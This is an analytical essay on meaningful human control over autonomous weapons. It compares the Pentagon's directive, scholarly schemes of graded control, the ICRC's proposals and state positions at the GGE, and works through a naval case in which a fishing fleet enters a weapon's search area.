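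In 2016 Human Rights Watch made the same distinction for remotely piloted armed drones, saying that their problems had more to do with how people used them than with the technology. It considered fully autonomous weapons different because no human makes the decision to fire, however the weapon is used. But that objection also applies in the permitted setting, so it doesn't depend on showing that the weapon will spread. Someone who rejects it will want to know why misuse should count for more with autonomous weapons than with artillery.

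A better answer is to compare the value of the permitted use with the harm from other uses. Artillery has so many lawful military uses that governments would not give it up to prevent unlawful ones. An autonomous weapon that was acceptable only in an uninhabited desert would offer less benefit for the risk. Defences against incoming missiles compare more favourably, because they can save a ship's crew in the few seconds available and are of little use for attacking civilians. Human Rights Watch accepted that automatic systems could do that job, and distinguished them from fully autonomous weapons because automatic systems follow a programmed sequence in a more structured environment.

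The objection is much stronger for weapons that target people. A camera drone that hunts soldiers in a desert could hunt protesters in a city, and many governments and armed groups would have a use for it. An anti-ship missile has fewer potential buyers and fewer targets outside naval warfare. It may also have more military value in its intended setting, since navies that have lost communications have few other ways to attack a distant warship.

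### Rules that withstand the objection

Prohibiting a type of weapon gives an army the least opportunity to misuse it. If an army has never bought or trained with autonomous weapons that target people, a commander cannot use them in a crisis and the government cannot give them to its police. The ICRC proposes wording that would forbid states to develop or use such weapons under any circumstances. The wording does not mention transfers, which the protocol on blinding lasers prohibits. Negotiators worried about proliferation would therefore have reason to add a ban on transfers. Armed groups could still assemble their own drones, and inspectors could still struggle to tell how a drone selected its targets.

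Technical limits normally stay with a weapon when someone sells or captures it. An armed group that obtained a missile with a short range, a narrow sensor and a reliable self-destruct device could at first do only what those features allowed. Physical features offer more protection than software settings, and inspectors can test some of them without knowing what an officer was thinking when the weapon was fired. But none of these features would stop an owner from launching the missile near a ferry.

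Export controls can help keep weapons from new users, but they do nothing to stop the original owner from misusing them. They are most promising for weapons with comparatively few suppliers, such as torpedoes and long-range anti-ship missiles. Exporting governments could refuse sales to buyers with a record of attacking civilians, or permit only versions whose limits the buyer could not easily remove. Controls on software and commercial drone parts would be much easier to evade.

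Limits on where a weapon may be used are easier to defend when combined with rules on how long it can search, what it can attack and when it must self-destruct. A missile that recognises only one class of destroyer and self-destructs after searching for two hours is of little use to a terrorist or a police force. The same missile is still dangerous near a busy port, even when used by the navy that bought it, because its target may be there.

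## Proposals for varying human control by situation

A rule that combines limits on place, time and targets must specify whether a stricter limit on one can offset a looser limit on another, and when a person must still supervise the weapon. The Pentagon adopted one answer as policy in 2012. Scholars and the ICRC have since proposed other answers, and they disagree most about who may loosen control.

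Two cases show how situations differ. At sea, a warship's radar detects ten anti-ship missiles 25 km away, all flying towards it at 300 metres a second. The crew has about 83 seconds before they arrive, or roughly eight seconds per missile if one person judges them in turn. On land, a loitering munition circles for up to two hours above the roads outside a town, looking for army trucks. Its operator has more time to decide, but civilians drive similar trucks, and a target could reach the town within minutes.

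### The Pentagon's directive

The US Department of Defense set out American policy in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and replaced with a new version on 25 January 2023. Both versions require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The phrase has no formal definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the environment where the weapon operates. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop".

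The directive limits time and area without giving figures. A weapon must complete its engagements within the period that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further human input. The 2023 version applies the same rule to the geographic area. The time limit could therefore be two hours or three months, depending on how long the commander intends the search to last.

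The stronger safeguard is a review by senior officials, which an autonomous weapon must pass unless it is exempt. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided they do not select people as targets. The warship's defences fit this exemption well. An operator watches them and can stop them, but with eight seconds per missile can do little more than switch the system off if something looks wrong.

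The loitering munition's classification depends on what its operator chose before launch. If the operator picked out a particular convoy, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and doesn't require a senior review. If it searches for any army truck, it is autonomous and requires one. The nearby town matters only when somebody decides what level of judgment is "appropriate" and when the commander applies the law of war, and it doesn't affect the classification.

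The line between the two categories is also unclear. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm launched at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt them one by one. If the targets were trucks driving at 40 km/h, they could be 13 km away when the drones arrived, possibly inside the town.

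The 2023 revision of the Pentagon's policy changed the procedure more than the limits. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the policy grew from 15 pages to 24, with new ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group to oversee reviews, but no major new restrictions. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the policy still did not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in drone strikes. It also urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers.

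In 2026, a White House memorandum on speeding up the military use of artificial intelligence ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. In June of that year, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the requirement of human judgment into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would also require supervision, a way to stop the weapon, a fail-safe that restores manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets.

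A statute would be harder to undo than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself. But the same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It also assigned a testing office to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, though the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

### Strict control unless states agree otherwise

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher of science Guglielmo Tamburrini based their scheme on the purpose of the human controller. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019) set out the scheme, and *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) developed it further. The scheme gives the human controller three functions, all of which must remain in every setting.

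A person has to act as a fail-safe, because machines make mistakes that people would not. Researchers have found image-recognition software that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A weapon might make fewer errors than soldiers overall but still make some that any soldier would have caught.

Someone must also be answerable for a crime, but a war crime generally requires intent or knowledge. If an autonomous weapon hits a school after a bizarre software error, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer can each plausibly say they did not foresee it.

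The remaining function is moral agency, which means a person rather than a machine makes the decisions that affect people's lives. The philosopher Susanne Burri denies that a machine's choice is disrespectful in itself, and compares an autonomous weapon to a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that killing calls for a moral decision as well as a check that the target is legitimate.

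Burri also argues that a conscientious commander would use the weapon only where it can recognise when lethal force is permissible, and would be to blame for using it anywhere else. This reply on accountability would suit supporters of looser control at sea. Amoroso and Tamburrini test it with a definition of control from another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, giving an order would bring it about and withholding the order would not. The commander must therefore be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one in the plan. That confidence may be justified for a short search of quiet water, but it would gradually disappear if the weapon spent two hours beside a town.

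To describe how much control a person has, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted a scale from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, changing its two loosest levels:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can override it or abort the attack.
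5. Software selects and attacks targets according to goals set during planning or at activation, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default for every weapon. A state that wants less control must persuade other states to agree to an exception for a particular weapon and use. Each exception is an "if-then" rule. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part gives the level of control. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in a setting that is structured enough, then a person must supervise it and be able to override it.

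The warship's defences would qualify for that exception, at level 4. The 2019 paper recognised that nobody can follow the machine's reasoning during a massed attack, and suggested a display that colours incoming objects by how closely they resemble known projectiles. An operator with eight seconds could at least notice an object that did not look like a missile.

Amoroso and Tamburrini treat loitering, learning and swarming as reasons for more human control because they make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict. The loitering munition would therefore stay at level 1 or 2, and a person would have to choose each truck. If the enemy jammed the communications link, the munition could not attack.

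Their exception for the high seas and for deserts without civilians allows only level 3, so someone must still approve each attack, partly to check whether the people aboard have surrendered or can no longer fight. A weapon that needs real approval for every target is not autonomous under the GGE's working definition. The frigate's anti-ship weapon, which searches for two hours without a communications link, would be at level 5. The scheme rules out level 5 unless the area and time are limited so tightly that the choice of target can be traced to a person.

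A British example gives this caution some support. The original Brimstone missile worked only by searching for targets inside a "kill box" that its operator had marked out. The Royal Air Force found this incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 it asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser. This is only one missile in one campaign, but the Royal Air Force did tighten human control because of where it was fighting.

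### The Dutch approach and the uniform rule

Amoroso and Tamburrini rejected two simpler rules. One was the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, under which human control is sufficient if commanders exercise it while planning the attack. This can work when the target is a depot whose position the planners know, but it works badly when the munition is searching for trucks that nobody has located. The state still owes a duty of care to civilians who drive into the area after launch, but its officers can no longer do anything to protect them.

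A defender of the Dutch approach could reply that good planning reduces this risk by setting tight limits on time and area. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept such limits as a substitute for later control only in the extreme case they allow at level 5.

A uniform rule could instead forbid autonomy in every weapon. Supporters of varying control thought this would outlaw defences such as the American Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, whose use against shells and missiles has caused little legal or ethical dispute. A warship's crew would have to approve every shot, and some missiles might get through in the meantime. A supporter of a uniform rule can avoid this result by defining such defences as outside the ban, as Human Rights Watch did when it classed them as automatic rather than fully autonomous. But this builds an exception into the definition, and states will argue about the definition instead.

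### Trading one kind of control for another

In the 2020 study by SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin and colleagues allow more flexibility. After a two-day workshop in June 2019, where experts worked through fictional uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, they concluded that no single combination of measures suited every situation.

The proposals keep two requirements fixed. The user must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects where it is used, and must exercise judgement and intent in the specific attack. To meet these requirements, the user combines controls on the weapon, controls on the environment and control through human–machine interaction. When one kind is weak, the others must be stronger.

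A warship's crew, for example, cannot identify and select ten incoming missiles at machine speed, so it needs tighter control over what the system may shoot at and who else is nearby. The crew could restrict the target profile to objects with a missile's speed and heading, and warn civilian aircraft and ships to keep away.

More human involvement would not necessarily make the defence safer. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. Boulanin and colleagues cite this as an example of operators trusting an automated system too little and ignoring or overriding its output.

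The army could have the loitering munition search a smaller area for less time and look for tanks instead of trucks. A target profile that civilian vehicles also fit is especially risky unless the army can reliably keep all such vehicles out of the area, which it could hardly do on the roads around a town. Even with these changes, Boulanin and colleagues would expect a person to supervise the weapon, because civilians might arrive after launch.

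Supervision also takes a lot of people. The study cites a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run a group of robots safely:

N_h = N_v + N_p + 1

In the formula N_h = N_v + N_p + 1, N_h is the number of people, N_v the number of vehicles and N_p the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. A single munition with one payload would need three people, and 20 such munitions would need 41. An army that wants to launch these weapons in large numbers therefore has a strong reason to replace supervision with something that needs fewer people.

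According to the study, however, most situations require all three kinds of control, and a weapon that targets people always needs human involvement during the attack. Controls on the environment can also fail when used alone, as warning signs and fences did with landmines.

But supervision may be unnecessary in narrow circumstances, when a weapon attacks only objects and the other controls give the user enough certainty. The frigate's weapon might meet both conditions over empty water, so Boulanin and colleagues could accept a launch that Amoroso and Tamburrini would normally forbid.

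### The ICRC's bans and limits

In May 2021 the ICRC called on states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon regardless of the operating environment. The first kind targets people, and the second has effects that users cannot sufficiently predict. The standard example of the second is a weapon whose software changes its own targeting after activation.

For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC recommended limits on targets, duration, area and scale. It also recommended restricting use to certain situations, such as places without civilians, and requiring supervision by someone who can intervene. Amoroso and Tamburrini place this at level 4 of their scale. On that reading, the frigate's weapon would not meet the recommendations because it had no link, even though its target and surroundings were acceptable.

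The warship's defences easily meet the limits, because an incoming missile is a military object with no crew and an operator is watching. The loitering munition's strike would probably kill the truck's driver, but the ban on targeting people does not cover the weapon because it searches for trucks. Other limits exclude it, since a truck is not military by nature and civilians are likely to be nearby. A version that searched only for tanks would meet the limit on targets, and whether it was acceptable would then depend on how close to the town it could search.

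The ICRC has since broadly kept this position. Its view that instructions given in advance are not enough is also an argument against replacing supervision entirely with settings.

Amoroso and Tamburrini mainly criticize how the ICRC's proposal would treat weapons that nobody has thought of yet. It would let a state field a new type of weapon that fell outside the two bans and met the general limits. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal, the state would first need other governments to agree to any control looser than level 2.

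### Who decides, and who has to prove the case

| Scheme | What is fixed | What varies | Who decides | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Some human judgement; senior review unless exempt | Its amount and form; time and area | Pentagon officials, then commanders | The office proposing the weapon, unless it is exempt |
| Graded levels (2019 and 2021) | Three human functions; a person chooses targets by default | Approval or supervision in agreed exceptions | States jointly | The state that wants an exception |
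| SIPRI and ICRC study (2020) | Reasonable certainty about effects; judgement in each attack | The mix of three kinds of control | The user, within any limits states agree | The user, before attacking |
| ICRC position (2021) | Two bans; supervision | Limits on target, time, area and situation | States set the limits and commanders apply them | Whoever objects to a weapon outside the bans |

The directive is the most exposed to a gradual loss of control. Officials need no other country's consent to interpret "specific target group" more broadly, grant a waiver or rewrite the policy. The weapon may not need new engineering either. Just Security describes the American company Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril markets the drone as supervised by an operator, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision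 to attack. A change of orders could therefore move the same drone from level 3 to level 4.

There is little public evidence that this has happened. Just Security interprets the directive as not currently authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and says it knows of no report that American forces have deployed one. But the Pentagon has not said so directly, and outsiders cannot see the reviews to check them.

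Under the SIPRI and ICRC approach, human control could weaken gradually through a series of reasonable trade-offs. Suppose jamming cuts the link to the loitering munition, and the army compensates by restricting its targets to tanks. The enemy then hides its tanks, so the army doubles the search time and moves the search area slightly further from the town. Each change looks modest compared with the one before, but the munition now searches for four hours without supervision. The requirement of reasonable certainty ought to prevent this, but the commander who wants to use the weapon also judges whether the requirement is met.

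The ICRC's proposed bans stay just as strict when fewer people are nearby, but a designer might avoid the ban on targeting people by making a weapon that targets the trucks carrying soldiers instead. The ban on unpredictable weapons also leaves room for interpretation, because predictability is a matter of degree. The ICRC's further limits on targets and situations would partly address these weaknesses if states made them binding.

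Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme would be the hardest to loosen, because no army could lower the required level of human control over a weapon on its own. That would also make it hard to get states to adopt the scheme. Governments that want flexibility could refuse to join, and those that did join might still disagree about whether a stretch of sea or desert was free of civilians. Operators can also come to approve attacks out of habit. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that faster weapons could reduce supervision to a formality, and that people trust machines too readily when their only task is to override them.

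They therefore want states to report every exception and the reasons for it. Their 2019 paper also discusses a proposal that states keep a record of each engagement and hand it to a treaty organisation if there is evidence of illegal autonomous operation. If the record included the time of each approval, investigators could see whether an operator had spent two minutes or two seconds studying the truck before approving the strike.

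## Does the context set the control, or does the required judgement set the context?

Schemes that vary human control by situation can start from the context, as Ireland did, or from the judgement a person has to make, as Human Rights Watch proposed. Governments and campaigners argued over these starting points on 28 May 2025, at an online GGE meeting open to states and observers.

### The meeting of 28 May 2025

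Varella (2025), in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, gives the three questions that the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, put to the meeting:

1. Does compliance with IHL always require direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets?
2. Or, by using the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", do states accept that people can sometimes exercise control more indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target?
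3. Which features of the context should decide how much judgement and control is necessary, and when?

In den Bosch had first raised these questions in Geneva that March. In *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice*, Varella (2025) called the discussion that followed one of the group's most thorough in recent years.

The chair also circulated a background paper, which warned that the usefulness of parameters set in advance depends on their quality. Mines Action Canada, a campaign group, thought the paper too relaxed about kill switches and recalled earlier discussions of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The United States and Article 36, the British group that coined the term "meaningful human control", disagreed about much else, but both objected to passages in which the weapon itself seemed to apply distinction or proportionality, duties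 that belong to people.

Human Rights Watch complained that the paper considered human control only as a means of complying with IHL and left out human rights law and ethics. If the only purpose of control is to protect civilians as IHL requires, the presence of fewer civilians on the open sea is a good reason to require less control there. But the number of civilians is only one consideration in deciding how much control is needed if control also serves an ethical purpose.

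Ireland answered the third question with a list of factors, starting with the operational environment, for which its example was the open sea. It also wanted more human judgement where targets are hard to distinguish, including people who can no longer fight. Other factors were the weapon's predictability and its ability to comply reliably with distinction and proportionality. Ireland said that every weapon needs context-appropriate judgement and control, and that states should prohibit any weapon that fails this test, so human control could not lapse even on the open sea.

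Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said that IHL does not always require direct control. Germany expected people to exercise most of their control before the weapon selects a target. Australia thought the level of control should depend on the context and the type of weapon, and Brazil thought it should depend on the system, its environment and its mission.

France put most weight on preparation. People would control the weapon while developing and programming it, and again when limiting its mission in time, space and objectives. But France also wanted an operator to be able to monitor the weapon's reliability during use, and said some situations would need more direct control, such as switching the weapon off where necessary and feasible.

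Britain said that people must be able to make informed judgements about using the weapon and to control its effects, and that they cannot do either without considering the context. Mexico agreed that the level of control could vary and was particularly concerned about populated areas. It wanted people to be able to intervene when the situation changed.

Austria said that people need control during both development and engagement. It also questioned the link between "indirect" and "before" in the chair's second question. Austria argued that indirect control is a different quality of control and need not end when the engagement starts. A patrol boat that kept fishermen out of a search area would be an example, because it would reduce the danger during the search without directly controlling the weapon.

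Russia and the United States opposed the term "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Russia accepted that testing, timely intervention and limits on targets, duration and area could count as human control, but wanted each state to choose its own methods. It also called the term subjective, though leaving the methods to each state would produce just as much variation. The United States said that control was only one way of complying with IHL and that states meant different things by the term. It preferred to set out the existing rules and the measures that help implement them. South Korea also worried that the term would cause confusion, and suggested adding a footnote or a one-page explanation if it stayed.

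*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) describes broad but weak agreement that war requires some form of context-appropriate human judgement, weak because it is unclear what people have agreed on in practice. The May meeting fits this description, since Austria and Australia both supported the term, but Austria wanted control throughout and Australia accepted the term as a compromise.

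Human Rights Watch agreed that people do not need absolute control, and that populated areas make weapons more dangerous. It doubted that autonomous weapons would be safe outside them, partly because weapons proliferate. It then reversed the chair's third question, arguing that the level of judgement and control should determine whether a context is appropriate, "not the other way around".

### One table read in two directions

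Suppose everyone agreed on which combinations of place and control were acceptable for an anti-ship weapon that searches for two hours. The entries below are invented for illustration.

| Where the weapon searches | Limits set before launch only | A person watches and can stop it | A person approves each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet open water | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| A shipping lane far from port | Not acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
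| The approaches to a busy port | Not acceptable | Not acceptable | Acceptable |

On Ireland's approach, a commander reads along a row. If she wants to search the shipping lane, somebody must at least watch the weapon. On the judgement-first view, a commander reads down a column. If his frigate has no data link, he can only set limits before launch, so he can use the weapon only in quiet open water. If the commander who wants to search the shipping lane also has no link, both methods rule out using the weapon there.

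The same holds for a table of any size. A commander who starts from the context may choose any form of control that is acceptable in it, and one who starts from the form of control may choose any context in which it is acceptable. Both methods permit the same launches, so people who share the table will agree on every case, whichever question they ask first.

Human Rights Watch is still right about one kind of priority, because nobody can fill in the table without knowing what the control is for. When Ireland says that a city calls for more direct control than the sea, it needs some standard for comparing them, and the obvious one is whether people can judge and limit the likely harm. iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on autonomous weapons, gave the example of two defensive systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. One only intercepts incoming munitions,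 while the other also fires back at their source. Good design and continued supervision might be enough for the interceptor, but the counterattack needs a different kind of control because somebody has to understand the situation at the source of the fire and make a legal judgement before using force.

The order of the questions also matters if an army can change the entries as it goes along. Enemy jamming is part of the context in the ordinary sense, so a commander might argue that approving each target is not "appropriate" when jamming makes it impossible, and relax the requirement just when control is weakest. The judgement-first view rules this out, because the commander may not use the weapon where jamming prevents the necessary judgement. Ireland's statement does not support the commander's argument either, since Ireland would prohibit weapons that fail the test, but the word "context-appropriate"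 does not exclude it. Russia's proposal would let each government keep its own table.

### Whether judgement can come before the attack

The two sides may also fill in the first column differently, because they disagree about when a person has to exercise judgement. Human Rights Watch told the meeting that "human control should be exercised at the time of attack, not long before", because the facts behind a proportionality assessment change quickly in a complex environment. A planner who sets the limits hours earlier may be relying on facts that are out of date by the time of the attack. The CCW GGE on LAWS (2019) had already recorded a view that human judgements have to be close in time to attacks to be meaningful.

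The phrase "at the time of attack" is imprecise. If an attack starts when a person activates the weapon, as the ICRC holds, a commander who weighs proportionality at launch has done so at the time of attack, even if the strike comes two hours later. Human Rights Watch seems to want more than that, but it also said that the value of pre-set parameters depends on how far ahead people set them, which makes timing a matter of degree. By that reasoning, a limit set ten minutes before a strike is much better than one set three months before, and one set two hours before is somewhere in between.

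Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, has made the strongest case for exercising judgement entirely in advance. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, which appeared online in November 2025, Wood (2026) defends the use of some weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch. The argument starts with an office thermostat. Someone who sets it to 72°F controls the temperature, although the thermostat does the adjusting without any understanding of the person's reasons. Suppose a colleague who falls ill in cold rooms is visiting, and the person forgets to change the setting. Wood says the person has neglected a duty but has not lost control of the thermostat.

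People can control a weapon in the same way, by setting limits on the operation and on the weapon's targets. Each limit removes some of the things that might go wrong. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration to tell a tank from a car, but can't tell a tank from a bulldozer. The user can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving heavy machinery. The user can also require several sensors to agree before the weapon strikes, or load a list of markings it must not attack.

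Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules for the weapon, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. For Wood, human control depends on the policy loop. If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one map square and sends a weapon that can do it, the weapon extends the soldier's will, and the soldier is responsible for what follows.

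Wood argues that a rule demanding more than this would ban too much. In 2016 Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and Human Rights Watch called for human control over individual attacks. Wood replies, like other critics of uniform rules, that this requirement would rule out missile defences. If control had to be direct and simultaneous to be meaningful, anti-tank mines, fire-and-forget missiles and even long-range artillery would be morally suspect too. The artillery comparison is the weakest, because the gunner has at least chosen where the shell will land.

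Wood is more persuasive about the weakness of last-moment approval. Decision-support software recommends targets and leaves the final choice to a person, who may simply defer to it, which Wood calls "will-offloading". A planner who spends an hour choosing a search area may exercise more judgement than an officer who accepts a recommended target in ten seconds. The Interagency Institute told the meeting in May 2025 that human control is meaningful only if the pace of operations stays within human cognitive limits. A rule about timing therefore also needs to cover how much time and information the person has.

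But Wood's argument supports looser control at sea less than it first appears to, because on Wood's definition a person can have control without having judged the harm at all. According to Wood, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still has meaningful control over the weapon and is using it with criminal negligence. Wood recognises this gap, saying that the argument is not a positive case for these weapons, that responsible use requires narrow limits on time and place, and that weapons that learn in the field probably should not be used at all.

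Wood also assumes that states and soldiers act in good faith, on the grounds that no rule would matter to people who did not. This assumption sets aside the worry about proliferation. It also leaves out the more ordinary case of a commander who acts in good faith but may be wrong, for example in believing the water is empty because the last report showed no activity.

The argument from proportionality also has a gap. Human Rights Watch described a complex and rapidly changing environment, while Ireland had chosen the open sea because it usually contains few civilians. If little is likely to change in two hours, a judgement made at launch may still be sound when the weapon strikes, but it is difficult to know beforehand that little will change.

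### Who has to show that a setting is suitable

In a real table many entries would be blank, and the starting point could then affect the result. In a stretch of ocean where few boats broadcast their positions, someone who begins by asking how much control the place needs may take the lack of known traffic as a sign that it needs little, while someone who begins with the required judgement first has to ask how an officer would find out what was there. Ireland said that weapons in places with few civilians "might" need less direct control, which leaves open who has to show that they need less.

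The ICRC reads existing law as requiring users to know what could trigger a weapon. In its example, a commander who activates a weapon without knowing what besides enemy military vehicles could trigger it has launched an indiscriminate attack. Additional Protocol I also requires a presumption, in cases of doubt, that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not a military objective. On this reading, ignorance counts against a launch whether the commander starts from the context or from the required judgement.

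The United States agrees that the person using the weapon must comply with distinction and proportionality, but denies that IHL contains a separate duty of human control. A critic of an American launch would therefore have to show that it broke one of the existing rules. Evidence that nobody could have stopped the weapon would help, but would not be enough by itself.

The GGE's draft says that context-appropriate judgement and control is necessary. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objects that the text does not make clear that a lack of control warrants a prohibition, and asks for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control. Under such a ban, a state would have to satisfy itself that people could control a weapon before building it, instead of leaving a commander to find a setting that made up for the lack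 of control.

Engineers can also set whether a weapon attacks or holds fire by default. Some systems attack unless a person vetoes the strike. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from a group of experts who campaign for robot arms control, argues that attacking by default undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians. It adds that operators under time pressure suppress their doubts and look for evidence that confirms the machine's choice. If a weapon needs permission to attack, an operator who is unsure can withhold it. Requiring permission suits a search for a destroyer much better than defence against a missile that will arrive in seconds.

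### Judgements that apply on an empty sea

Ireland's comparison between the sea and the city concerned civilians, but an attacker must also make some judgements about the people aboard the target. If a destroyer's crew has surrendered, another attack is unlawful however far away the nearest civilian is. The ICRC notes, in discussing soldiers on land, that there is no single legally agreed way to surrender and that states interpret even a white flag differently. Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium take it as surrender.

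A destroyer's value as a target can also change, so somebody has to judge whether sinking the ship still serves a purpose. Ireland's approach can account for this because its list treated the nature of the target separately from the environment and mentioned people who can no longer fight. A commander who followed the whole list would not relax control merely because the water was empty.

A deeper disagreement is about who decides to kill. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) require the human controller to act as a moral agent, which matters as much for sailors in mid-ocean as for civilians in a port. People who accept this requirement can still disagree about whether a commander who sets narrow limits has made the decision to kill. Wood's argument implies that the commander has. Those who disagree will mark the whole first column of the table as unacceptable. Changing the order of the questions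 won't resolve this disagreement, because the two sides fill in the table differently.

At the GGE's March 2025 session, the United States argued that it is more ethical to use a computer that saves lives on the battlefield than to let civilians die. This argument is serious where an autonomous weapon would harm fewer civilians than the alternative. It is weaker on an empty sea, where there are no civilians to save. The appeal to proportionality is weaker there for the same reason, so a defender of the judgement-first view has to rely on the crew's claims or on the chance that the sea will not stay empty.

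### A fishing fleet enters the search area

A frigate clears an anti-ship weapon to search a square of sea 50 km on each side for two hours. The weapon looks for one class of enemy destroyer. No civilian vessel is in the square at launch, but after an hour 20 fishing boats move in. The weapon might mistake one of them for the destroyer, or it might find the destroyer with boats close by.

On Ireland's approach, the commander first looks at the context. The target is a warship, the profile is narrow and the search is short, all of which count in favour of relying on limits set before launch. But the commander also has to allow for foreseeable changes during the search, so checking the square itself is not enough. A boat travelling at 10 knots covers about 37 km in two hours, so any boat within 37 km of the edge could be inside before the search ends. The area to check is:

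50² + (4 × 50 × 37) + (π × 37²) ≈ 14,200 square km

That is almost six times the area of the square. At the rough densities given earlier, it would hold about one detectable vessel in average open ocean and at least 14 in average coastal waters. Cutting the search to one hour would reduce the area to about 7,300 square km. Limits set beforehand may be enough if the commander finds no fleet within reach, but if there is one, somebody has to watch the search and be able to stop it.

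On the judgement-first view, the commander first asks whether an officer could judge the likely civilian harm just before the weapon strikes, and act on that judgement. The officer would need a current picture of the square, perhaps from an aircraft, and a working link to the weapon. Under a strict version, the commander could not launch without these, however quiet the sea is. Under a milder version, the commander could rely on a judgement made at launch if the search were short enough for it to remain sound. The milder version is hard to distinguish from Ireland's approach, because both depend on how likely the situation is to change.

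When the fleet arrives, the officer with a link has the same duties on either view. The limits set at launch no longer protect everyone in the square, so the officer has to make a new judgement. Depending on the weapon, the officer could suspend the search, move it away from the boats, or require approval before any strike. Mexico has demanded the ability to intervene when the situation changes, as it does here. If the officer cannot tell how close the boats are to a possible target, the safe course is to stop the weapon.

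Without a link, the frigate can only try to get the boats to leave. It could broadcast a warning, although this might reveal the operation, and it would have to act quickly because a boat that has sailed straight in for 20 minutes needs another 20 to get out. Meanwhile, the weapon has an hour left to search. If it examined all 20 boats and had a 2% chance of wrongly attacking each one, as assumed earlier, the chance of at least one wrongful attack would be about a third.

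Ireland's approach now calls for direct control that nobody has. Whether the commander was wrong to launch depends on whether the fleet's arrival was reasonably foreseeable. On the strict judgement-first view, the launch was wrong from the start, because the commander knew that nobody could respond to a change. Wood would say that the commander still controlled the weapon in the relevant sense and remains responsible for it. Wood compares such risks to the chance that circumstances change while a bullet is in the air, but accepts that longer delays require more extensive precautions, which matters here because an hour gives fishermen far more time to move than a bullet's flight does.

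| | The commander could foresee the fleet | The commander could not foresee the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| An officer has a link and a current picture | Both views can permit the launch; the officer must respond when the fleet arrives | Both views can permit the launch; the officer must respond when the fleet arrives |
| Nobody can reach the weapon | Neither view permits the launch | Ireland's approach may permit the launch; the strict judgement-first view does not |

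The two views give different answers only when nobody can reach the weapon and the commander had good reason to expect the water to stay empty. This case matters most to a navy that wants autonomous weapons for the open sea.

The ICRC would narrow this case further. Where people cannot supervise and deactivate the weapon, the ICRC would require it to have a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism. It also says the rules on precautions may require a commander to choose another weapon, if an available one would let a person intervene and so reduce civilian harm. A frigate commander with an aircraft overhead and a missile that accepts new instructions would have trouble justifying the use of a weapon that has no link.

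A self-destruct timer set for two hours does not protect the fishermen during the second hour. Engineers could instead design the weapon to shut down unless it receives a signal at regular intervals, such as every ten minutes. An officer who saw the fleet, or lost sight of the square, could then stop the weapon by not sending the next signal. But an enemy could disable the weapon by jamming the signal, and the frigate would risk revealing its position each time it transmitted.

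## What states have agreed about context and control

States have agreed on several general texts about context and control, but never on how much control an autonomous weapon needs on the open sea. None of the texts is a treaty. The GGE adopted the latest by consensus on 4 September 2026. Governments that want very different rules accepted it, partly because they interpret its main phrases differently.

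### The guiding principles of 2019

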